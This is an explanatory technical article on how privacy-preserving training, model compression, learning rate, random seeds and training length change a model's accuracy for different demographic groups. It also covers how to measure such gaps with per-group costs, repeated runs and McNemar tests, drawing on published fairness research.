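# How privacy-preserving training, compression and learning rate change a model's errors across groups

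## Why the same data can produce models that fail different people

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. A developer collects the examples, such as photographs of faces with each person's age, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the recorded answers. The developer also has to decide how fast the procedure adjusts the model and how long it runs. Some developers add differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the trained model, and many shrink the finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Two teams that make these decisions differently will produce different models from the same data, and those models may have the same overall accuracy but be wrong about different people.

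*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an example from hiring. Two different dividing lines separate past applicants into accepted and rejected with the same overall accuracy. The first line is more accurate for one group of applicants than for the other, while the second is equally accurate for both. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy cannot tell which line training has produced.

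### How training works

Training adjusts a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. For each example, a formula called the loss gives a single number that is large when the model's output is badly wrong and close to zero when it is right. Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which measures how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over millions of examples at every step would take too long, so developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients into g, replaces θ with θ − η·g, and repeats with the next batch. Here θ is the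 model's parameters and η is the learning rate.

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by the developer rather than learned from data, and *Where do large learning rates lead us* ranks it as perhaps the most important one. The starting parameters and the order of the batches are random, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs with otherwise identical settings can therefore give different models if their seeds differ.

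Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so each group's average loss is weighted by its share of the examples. A group that supplies 5% of the examples gets 5% of the weight, however badly the model performs on it.

### Measuring errors by group

The group error rate is the share of wrong outputs among the people or examples that belong to one group. The gap is the difference in error rate or accuracy between two groups under one model, and a model has accuracy parity when that gap is zero. Other criteria look at particular kinds of output. Take a lender's model that predicts who will repay:

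- Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would in fact repay, the model approves the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would not repay.
- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for every group, whoever would repay.

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto express two definitions of fairness as conditions on probabilities. Demographic parity holds when the decision is independent of the group, and equalized odds holds when the decision is independent of the group given the true answer. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, point out that formal definitions of fairness tend to be incompatible with one another, so people have to choose which to prioritize.

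In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in fairness research, and "disparate impact" is a good example. In the literature on private training, it means that privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In American discrimination law, it means that a seemingly neutral practice produces worse outcomes for a protected group. A common legal test is the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate for the protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the reference group. If a model approves 30% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 0.6 and the model fails the test, even if it is equally accurate for both groups.

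*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the term in this second sense. It reports that a basic logistic regression trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, amplified the racial disparity in that data by 20.58%. This figure measures who received favourable predictions, so it cannot be compared with a loss of accuracy.

A small gap in accuracy does not prove that a model is fair, either. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data faithfully reflect an unequal world. Error rates can also mislead if the recorded answers are wrong more often for one group (label bias), because they then measure how often the model disagrees with a faulty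 record. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias mattered more than underrepresentation, which the literature had stressed.

Despite these limits, group error rates show losses that the overall figure hides. Suppose a developer changes one setting, and 5% of users lose 20 points of accuracy while everyone else loses none. Average accuracy falls by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, but if the small group's accuracy was 85% before, its error rate rises from 15% to 35%. If the other 95% of users gained 1.1 points from the same change, the average would rise slightly, and a developer who watched only the average would count the change as an improvement.

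### Is bias only a data problem?

Many researchers would attribute such gaps to the data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) recounts the best-known exchange. In June 2020, a tool that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and added that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal.

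Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*, calls it a myth that a model only reflects the bias in its dataset, arguing that some design choices produce more harm than others. Hooker also points out that resampling or reweighting the data is costly, and that it works only if the developer knows in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and has complete labels for them and their proxies. A better design choice may reduce some of the same bias without those labels. Nieto and colleagues also look beyond the data, since a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to obtain from an unequal society.

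A fair reply to Hooker is that a learning rate or a pruning method contains no information about race or sex. If every group were equally common, equally hard to classify and equally well labelled, it is hard to see why either choice would hurt one group more than another. On this view, these choices affect groups differently because of an imbalance already in the data.

Stinson's own example partly supports the reply. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The rule is harmless in the abstract and did harm because surnames are unevenly distributed, but the sensible fix was still to change the rule.

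Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested whether training can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when the data is balanced. They trained a separate network on each of two equally large groups and measured the difference in accuracy. Then they trained one network on both groups, measured the difference again, and divided it by the first. A ratio above 1 means that joint training widened the gap beyond what the difficulty of the groups would predict. On tasks built from a standard set of small images, ResNet-18, a widely used image network, had a ratio of 1.19. The much simpler LeNet had a ratio of 0.84, but the simpler models also performed poorly overall, which may be why their accuracy differed less between groups.

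The effect also appeared with photographs of people. Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age on FairFace, a collection of faces with race labels, using the same number of images and the same spread of ages for each race. The network did worse on faces that annotators had labelled Black than on those of most other groups, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than expected from training on each group separately. For faces labelled white, joint training narrowed the gaps. Adding the spare images of Black-labelled faces, about 1.6 times the balanced number, narrowed the gap with every other group, and helped more than drawing the existing images twice as often.

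Equal group sizes therefore do not guarantee equal accuracy, and the choice of network changes the size of the gap. But some groups in these experiments were still harder for the network than others, partly because of the images themselves. The evidence best fits an interaction in which the data must contain some difference between groups, and the training procedure determines how much of that difference becomes error. A developer whose data are already fixed can change only the training procedure. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests that such a change can leave accuracy nearly intact, because in its data, picking the model with the lowest disparate impact would have reduced accuracy very little.

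### Why rare examples tend to suffer first

Most of the effects of privacy, compression and training settings on groups go back to a common mechanism, which starts with the weights in the average. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work it out for a deliberately simple case. Each class k makes up a share πₖ of the data and has its own parameter wₖ, which training should bring to zero. The loss for the class is ½wₖ². Gradient descent on the average loss then gives, after t steps,

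wₖ(t) = (1 − η·πₖ)ᵗ · wₖ(0).

With a learning rate of 1 and two classes that make up 95% and 5% of the data, the common class has 5% of its starting distance left after one step. The rare class still has 95% left and needs 45 steps in total to get down to 10%. Raising the learning rate doesn't fix this, because larger steps soon overshoot on the common class and make training unstable.

The same thing happens in real networks. Kunstner and colleagues took the MNIST handwritten digits, with about 5,000 examples in each of ten classes, and added some 10,000 artificial classes with five examples each, so that common and rare classes each made up half the data. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, made progress on both. These experiments measured loss on training examples, so they show slow learning but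 not how accurate the models are on new cases. *EQPO* (2025) derives a similar result for a reinforcement-learning method used on language models, where the gradient from each patient group grows in proportion to its number of samples and the majority improves first.

Models also learn harder groups more slowly. In Bell and Sagun's balanced experiment, accuracy on the training images rose more slowly for the harder group. Both groups eventually reached 100%, but the accuracy gap remained on new images. According to *Let’s Agree to Agree*, networks of the same design learn the examples in a dataset in a consistent order, and that order is similar across designs. In *Benchmarking Fairness in Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), one face recognition network exceeded 80% accuracy on African faces almost immediately but started at 4.5% on Indian faces. Accuracy on Indian faces took several passes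 through the data to catch up, so stopping training early would have left a large gap between the two groups.

A model can get some examples right only by memorising them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that a model trained with the example labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, memorisation is 0.8.

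Feldman observes that classes consist of many subpopulations, as pictures of birds cover many species, angles and backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common, while many others are each rare but together make up a good part of the data. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations therefore appear exactly once. One example is not enough to determine whether its subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, and so will appear again among new cases, or is so rare that learning it is useless. To be as accurate as possible, a training procedure must therefore memorise both kinds.

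Feldman draws 50,000 examples from a distribution over 50,000 items, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples appear only once, and a procedure that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

Feldman then applies the theory to two hypothetical groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations and ten possible labels. One supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Even the best possible procedure errs on 1.8% of the larger group and 11.3% of the smaller. Limiting memorisation to one half for every example lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller, so the gap grows from 9.5 points to 11.5. Scarce data still explain most of that gap. A group with plenty of examples but five times as many subpopulations loses 3.1 points, so variety can do nearly as much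 harm as small numbers. These results assume that the other examples give no clue to a label, which is harsher than most real tasks.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real images. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, then scored how much each example was memorised by comparing the networks trained with it to those trained without it. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test images whose accuracy depended strongly on memorised training images, and 1,298 of these depended on a single training image. Memorisation mattered much less for the MNIST digits, which vary little.

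Limits on training time, the influence of single examples or the model's capacity therefore tend to affect rare cases first. Early stopping ends training before the model has learned them. DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, caps the influence of each example, and an example unlike any other has no similar examples to make up for the influence it loses. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, which leaves less capacity for exceptions.

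This is a tendency with exceptions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets, and that memorising wrong labels can hurt when there are many of them. Kunstner and colleagues made the examples in a heavily imbalanced dataset almost unrelated to one another, and gradient descent learned all of it quickly. Less training can also reduce a bias. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that stopping the language model Pythia-6.9b early would have reduced its accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7% and improved its result on a measure of gender bias by 92.5%.

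*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reviews exceptions for private training too. An overrepresented group can lose more accuracy than others if its examples produce larger gradients. Many early studies also trained the private model with hyperparameters chosen for the ordinary one. When later researchers tuned the private model separately, the unequal loss of accuracy did not always appear, so some of the harm that the early studies attributed to privacy may have come from poor hyperparameters.

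## Measuring how much one design choice changes group errors

To find out whether a design choice hurt some group, a developer has to compare models that differ in that choice alone. If a team compresses a model and also retrains it on newer data, nobody can tell which change moved the error rates. A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the training data, the test set, the groups and the main metric before training anything.
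2. Train a baseline, then a second version in which one choice differs.
3. Repeat both versions with several seeds, using the same seeds for each where possible.
4. Measure accuracy in each group for every run, average over the seeds, and work out what the change cost each group and how far those costs differ.
5. Report each change in percentage points and also as a proportion of the group's original error rate.

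Settings that work well for the baseline may work badly for the changed version, as happened in early studies of private training. A careful developer therefore runs the comparison twice, once with the same settings for both versions and once with each version tuned separately. The first comparison isolates the effect of the design choice, and the second measures what a competent team would lose by adopting it.

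### Cost to a group and excessive risk

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, define what each group pays for privacy. The same formula works for any other design choice:

cost(k) = acc(baseline, k) − E[acc(changed model, k)]

Here k is a group, acc is the share of correct answers in that group, and E is the average over the randomness of training. A positive value means the group lost accuracy. The baseline also varies with the seed, so a developer should average that term too. Subtracting one group's value from another's gives the difference in their accuracy losses. Esipova and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference, but keeping the sign shows which group lost more.

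Excessive risk applies the same idea to the loss:

excessive risk(k) = E[loss(changed model, k)] − loss(baseline, k)

The order of subtraction is reversed because a higher loss is worse. Suppose the baseline gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the changed model gives it 0.6. Both models answer correctly, so accuracy doesn't change, but a common loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Excessive risk therefore measures damage even when it hasn't yet caused wrong answers. It is also easier to analyse mathematically, and *Differentially Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021) defines private training as perfectly fair when the excessive risk gap is zero for every group. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. An example whose right answer gets a probability of 0.001 adds as much loss as about 65 examples whose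 right answers get 0.9.

Which group appears more harmed can depend on whether the change in error rate is measured in absolute or relative terms. If one group's error rate rises from 2% to 4% and another's from 20% to 24%, the second group has the larger absolute increase, at 4 percentage points against 2. But the first group has the larger relative increase, because its error rate doubled while the second group's rose by a fifth. A report that gives only one of these measures lets its author choose which group appears more harmed.

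### Why one training run is not enough

With a single run of each version, a developer cannot separate the effect of the design choice from the effect of the random seed. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) examined language models fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments. Across seeds, the balanced accuracy of one model, DeBERTa-L, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its equalized-odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A team comparing one run of each design could therefore see the gap differ by 0.19 even if the design choice had no effect on it.

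Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the source of this variation. They trained small networks on census records of 195,665 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000. They measured the gap using average odds, which averages the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. They trained 50 networks changing both the starting weights and the data order each time, 50 changing only the starting weights, and 50 changing only the data order.

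When both the starting weights and the data order varied, the gap between groups differed widely from run to run, far more than overall performance did. Changing only the data order produced just as wide a spread, but changing only the starting weights produced little. Ganesh and colleagues also tracked the gap from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. In networks with different starting weights but the same data order, the gaps rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for networks with the same starting weights but different data orders. For networks trained to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, the corresponding correlations were 0.92 and 0.01. The contrast also held at a higher learning rate and a smaller batch size, but weakened somewhat when the networks randomly dropped connections during training.

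Data order matters so much because the most recent training steps affect the model most, and predictions for some groups change more easily than for others. After about 100 epochs, the networks' predictions had stabilized for most people but remained uncertain for underrepresented groups. Women earning over $50,000 were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once in later epochs was almost twice that of any other group. Training for 3,000 epochs instead of 300 did not stabilize the gap between groups.

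Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from different points in 50 runs and trained each for one more epoch, about 1,070 steps, with the examples in the same order. The gaps between groups had varied widely across the networks, but became more similar after this epoch. The researchers then kept every example but rearranged the order so that the end of the epoch contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. One epoch in this order narrowed the gap about as well as established methods of reducing bias, with little change in overall performance. Ending with one high earner for every three low earners made the gap wider than the baseline's, and also widened it in networks that already used a bias-reduction method. A developer could therefore reorder the last epoch to make a model pass an audit, and a saboteur could reorder it to make the model fail.

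This finding also suggests that a single run could replace repeated runs. Ganesh and colleagues compared the gaps at the end of 200 runs with the gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The two distributions were nearly the same, and checking 50 epochs of one run took a fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs. But the method needs a long period of training after accuracy has levelled off, so it can't be used for a large model that passes through its data only once.

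Training runs can differ even with a fixed seed, because parallel hardware can carry out the same calculation in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) ran each of 27 training methods 16 times with identical data, settings and seed. For one method, the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. For another, one run scored 17.9% on a disparate-impact measure and a second scored 20.4%, so only the first met the 20% limit that corresponds to the four-fifths rule.

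Variation between runs can reverse a conclusion. In a single run, one method for reducing bias scored 6.1% and its baseline scored 7.8%, so the method appeared to reduce bias. Over 16 runs, the method averaged 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%. Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that only 34.4% had used more than one run.

### How much of the variation is real

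Some of the difference between seeds comes from the limited size of the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so their advantage on the first half was mostly due to chance in which images it contained.

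In fully trained networks, errors on different images were almost independent of one another. If item i is wrong in a share εᵢ of runs, the variance of measured accuracy on n items is then

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

If a minority group has 200 test items, and the model gets each of 40 of them right in half its runs, the standard deviation of the group's accuracy across runs is √(40 × 0.25)/200, or 1.6 percentage points, even if no run is truly better for that group than another. In a group of 2,000, the same 40 items would give a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Small groups therefore seem to have unstable accuracy partly because they have few test items.

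Jordan found exceptions when training was short or unstable, and when the test data differed from the training data. The last exception matters here because training data often cover underrepresented groups poorly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found this exception in speech recognition. They adapted an existing model, Granite-Speech-2B, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings and six seeds. The word error rate (roughly, the share of words the model gets wrong) differed between seeds by 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection with more varied speakers.

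When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the margin of error due to the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. The seeds had therefore produced real differences in how the models handled accents, which the usual check on audiobook speech could not have revealed.

The same experiment compared the effect of the seed with the effect of how much the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. This compression shortens the input but doesn't change the model's size. Ginjala and colleagues trained the system at three compression levels, with three seeds each. Their main measure was the difference in word error rate between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest rates, divided by the overall rate. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression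 for 8.3%. For gender and age gaps, compression accounted for most of the variation, at 87.5% and 90.8% respectively.

Using a larger and more varied training set also changed how the spread between seeds compared with the spread between compression levels. At 460 hours of data, the seed spread was larger in 23 of 30 combinations of grouping and metric. At 960 hours, it was larger in only 6. A developer therefore can't reuse an estimate of seed variation from another project, or even from an earlier version of the same one.

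Once the developer has estimated the standard deviation between seeds, σ, two single runs must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, before the difference exceeds what seeds alone usually produce. For the ethnicity measure σ was 0.108, which gives a threshold of 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, each version needs about

2 · (2.8 · σ/d)² seeds.

Ginjala and colleagues also measured the ratio of the worst group's word error rate to the best group's. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in that ratio takes five seeds per version for ethnicity but 94 for accent, which they describe as "more than anyone will train". They estimated σ from six runs, so these seed counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

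### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer compresses a model and tests the original and compressed versions on the same 2,000 items, 200 of which belong to a minority group. The compressed model gets some items wrong that the original got right, and corrects some of the original's errors.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Right before compression | 1,710 (95%) | 170 (85%) | 1,880 (94%) |
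| Answers broken | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Answers fixed | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Right after compression | 1,704 (94.67%) | 160 (80%) | 1,864 (93.2%) |
| Cost in points | 0.33 | 5 | 0.8 |

Overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points, which many teams would accept in return for a cheaper model. Accuracy falls by a third of a point for the majority and by 5 points for the minority. In relative terms, the minority's error rate rises by a third, from 15% to 20%, and the majority's by about a fifteenth.

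McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain the minority's loss. It sets aside the items that both versions got right or both got wrong and looks only at the 18 answer flips. If compression did no harm on average, each flip would be as likely to fix an answer as to break one, like the toss of a coin. The probability of four or fewer fixes in 18 flips is then

(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 0.015.

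Doubling this probability, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same test on the majority's 34 flips gives a p-value of 0.39, so chance could easily explain that result.

Pairing the answers makes McNemar's test better at detecting real differences. If the developer compared 85% with 80% as though the scores came from two separate sets of 200 people, the p-value would be about 0.19 and the loss would look like noise. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, found that such an unpaired test often missed real differences and in some situations raised too many false alarms, while McNemar's test rarely raised false alarms.

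The exact calculation used here is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. With the false alarm limit set at 5%, the exact version's rate averaged about 2%, and this strictness made it miss real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which never exceeded the 5% limit in their scenarios. It subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided p-value, which here gives 0.031 − 0.012 = 0.019.

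To judge whether the minority lost more than the majority, the developer needs a margin of error on the difference between their losses, because a low p-value for the minority and a high one for the majority do not prove it. The difference is 4.67 points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.5 to 8.8. The data therefore support a larger loss for the minority, but how much larger is very uncertain.

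With only 50 minority items and the same rates of breaking and fixing, the developer would expect about four broken answers and one fixed. The measured loss would be 6 points, but the exact p-value would be 0.38. Even if all five flips had broken an answer, the p-value would be 0.06. The smallest loss that would bring it below 0.05 is 12 points, from six broken answers and no fixes. If the true loss were 5 points, as in the example, the test would detect it only about 6% of the time. Fifty items can therefore reveal a very large loss, but finding "no significant loss" is almost no evidence that there was none. To detect the 5-point loss 80% of the time, the developer would need about 280 minority items.

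McNemar's test also compares only these two models. Dietterich distinguishes choosing between finished models from choosing between training methods. A company that builds one model into a blood-cell analyser needs to know which finished model is better, while a company that sells a mail filter that keeps learning from each customer's mail needs to know which method works better. A McNemar test on the finished model is the right check for a developer about to release one compressed model, but a claim that a compression method harms minorities in general requires repeating the comparison across seeds.

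### How a careful comparison can still mislead

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a test set of 2,000 items has an average of 50 per combination. Checking only the larger groups is also risky, because a model can appear fair on two attributes separately and fail completely for groups defined by both, as *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) warns. For example, if equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for loans, a lender that approves only Black men and white women would approve half of each sex and half of each race but reject every Black woman.

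If a group is very small, no result could show a statistically significant disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit for unequal rejection rates. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections for the difference to be significant. If the model rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, lets the user exclude groups below a minimum size. This avoids false alarms, but readers may assume that a missing group is unharmed. It is better to list the group and mark its result as undetermined.

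An auditor who can collect new test data can plan the sample size in advance. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the number of items needed to detect a gap between two groups under one model. By its formula, detecting a gap between 90% and 85% accuracy with 80% power takes about 1,360 items, if about 620 come from the first group and 740 from the second. If the second group makes up only 10% of the sample, the total rises to about 4,300. The sample size also depends on the metric. For a model that predicts income, auditing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as auditing demographic parity, partly because only people whose true label is positive count towards a true positive rate.

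Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If compression harmed no group and an auditor tested 40 independent groups at the 0.05 level, two would on average look harmed by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 for 40 groups. The minority's p-value of 0.03 in the worked example would then no longer count as evidence. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, instead resample the test data repeatedly to bound the disparities of all groups at once. An auditor can also name one main group and one main metric in advance, as Ginjala and colleagues did, and treat every other result as a hypothesis to test later.

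No single metric can stand in for all the others. Of the 22 bias-reduction methods that Qian and colleagues tested, 15 made at least one of seven bias metrics worse, and different metrics can also give conflicting results for private training. Some metrics also vary with overall accuracy. In the speech experiment, the ratio between the worst and best accent groups had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall word error rate. When Ginjala and colleagues removed the part of the ratio that overall accuracy explained, only 4% of its variation between seeds remained. A developer who saw that ratio rise could easily conclude that the model was less fair when it was just less accurate overall.

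A gap can also narrow while accuracy falls for every group. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) describes a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for group A and from 80% to 70% for group B after private training. The change is a success if judged by the gap alone, but unfair to A if judged by the difference between the two drops, even though the groups end up equal. Neither measure shows that B's error rate, which was already higher than A's, rose from 20% to 30%. The developer should therefore publish each group's accuracy before and after private training, and calculate the gap and the drops from those figures.

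### What a developer can check without group labels

Many developers don't know which groups their users belong to, because they never asked or the law restricts collecting that data. They can still run the old and new versions of a model on the same inputs and collect every input on which the answer changed. This requires no group labels or correct answers, and it works for compressed language models as well as classifiers.

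The flips are worth reading because they are likely to include a disproportionate number of people from underrepresented groups. Ganesh and colleagues saw this in predictions that changed between epochs. In the worked example, the minority makes up 10% of the test items but 18 of the 52 flips, or 35%. A random sample of 52 test items would include about five from the minority on average.

If many of the flipped items share a feature, such as a dialect, poor lighting or unusual employment, the reviewer has a group to investigate. The next step is to label a fresh sample for that feature and measure the harm to the group. Reusing the original sample would exaggerate the effect, because the reviewer picked the feature for being common among its flipped items.

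A developer can also measure how many answers flip without a design change by comparing two baseline models trained with different seeds, or two late epochs of one run. If two baselines disagree on 50 of 2,000 items, then 52 flips after a design change is not an unusual number, although it may still matter whether those flips made answers better or worse. Checking this requires the correct answers. In the example, 14 of the minority's 18 flips were for the worse, which a list of changed outputs alone would not show.

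The list of flips also omits errors that both versions make. In the example, the original model was wrong on 30 minority items, and compression fixed only four of them. The other 26 are not on the list, so a group with a high error rate in both versions can go unnoticed until someone collects labels for it.

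## Setting the learning rate, batch size, optimizer and training length

To train a model, a developer picks a learning rate, a batch size (the number of examples averaged at each step), an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and a training length. All four affect how much the model learns from patterns that appear in only a few examples.

### How step size and training time affect a rare pattern

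In the simple case that Kunstner and colleagues worked out, common and rare classes each had a parameter of their own. For two patterns instead of classes, the share of the initial error left on each after t steps is

(1 − η·λ)ᵗ

where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the pattern shows up in the average gradient. Let λ be 0.95 for a common pattern and 0.05 for a rare one.

| Learning rate | Steps | Error left on common pattern | Error left on rare pattern |
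|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.005% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 100 | practically 0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 2.2 | 100 | about 5,500 times the start | 0.001% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, a model almost fully learns the common pattern in 100 steps but keeps most of its error on the rare one. A rate ten times higher reduces the rare pattern's error to 0.6% in the same number of steps, while the lower rate needs about 1,000. When η·λ is small, the remaining error is close to e^(−η·λ·t), so the learning rate and the number of steps affect it only through their product. A team that halves the learning rate to make training smoother, without adding steps, in effect halves the training on the rare pattern, though its results on the common pattern will look the same as before.

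Training diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/0.95, or about 2.1, because it overshoots on the common pattern. Many developers therefore start with a high rate and lower it later. Running 50 steps at a rate of 1 and then 50 at 0.1 leaves 6% of the initial error on the rare pattern, ten times as much as running all 100 steps at a rate of 1.

Early stopping, which ends training once results on held-out data stop improving, can hide the same problem. Suppose the developer watches an average loss that weights the two squared errors by 0.95 and 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first ten steps remove 83% of the starting loss, while steps 101 to 110 remove less than 0.2% of it. Stopping at step 100 would look sensible, although 61% of the error on the rare pattern remains.

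Unlike this model, a real network shares parameters between patterns, so learning one can help or disturb another. Each step also uses a random batch, which adds noise. The formula describes training error, which a network can remove by memorising the examples without learning the pattern behind them. Experiments with spurious correlations also contradict the formula's implication that extra steps always make up for a low learning rate.

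### Learning rate and spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label for most training examples but fails for some groups. If most camels in the training photographs stand on sand, a network can learn to recognise sand and will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. The cow on the beach is a conflicting example, meaning that its spurious feature, the sand, is associated with the wrong label.

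Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested how much the learning rate changes a network's reliance on spurious features. They trained most networks at a constant rate until the network classified every training example correctly, usually with at least three seeds. They tried higher and higher rates until training broke down or test accuracy fell drastically. They built the spurious correlation into most of the datasets, with 2.5% of examples conflicting with it in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST and 10% in the others they built this way. They then tested the networks on data in which the spurious feature carried no information about the label.

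| Dataset and network | Feature that determines the label | Spurious feature | Learning rates | Lowest and highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | shape of a digit | its colour | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% and 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | left digit | brighter right digit | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% and 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 | object in a photograph | digit joined to it | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% and 47.5% |
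| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | object in a photograph | type of image corruption | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% and 47.8% |
| Parity, small network | odd or even count in a long string of bits | the same for a short string | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3% and 85.7% |

Average accuracy over the whole test set generally rose with the learning rate. This average mostly reflects accuracy on conflicting images, those whose colour doesn't match their digit. The Colored MNIST test set has ten colours and ten digits, and the two are unrelated, so about nine in ten images conflict. If a network classified every matching image correctly, its accuracy on conflicting images would have been about 65% at the bottom of the range and 91% at the top, and the gap between the two groups would have shrunk from 35 points to 9.

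The learning rate's effect on accuracy depended on the network. On Colored MNIST, tuning the learning rate changed accuracy by 3 points in a simple fully connected network, 23 in ResNet18 and 31 in the larger ResNet50. On MNIST-CIFAR, the simple network's accuracy stayed between 35.2% and 35.4% whatever the learning rate.

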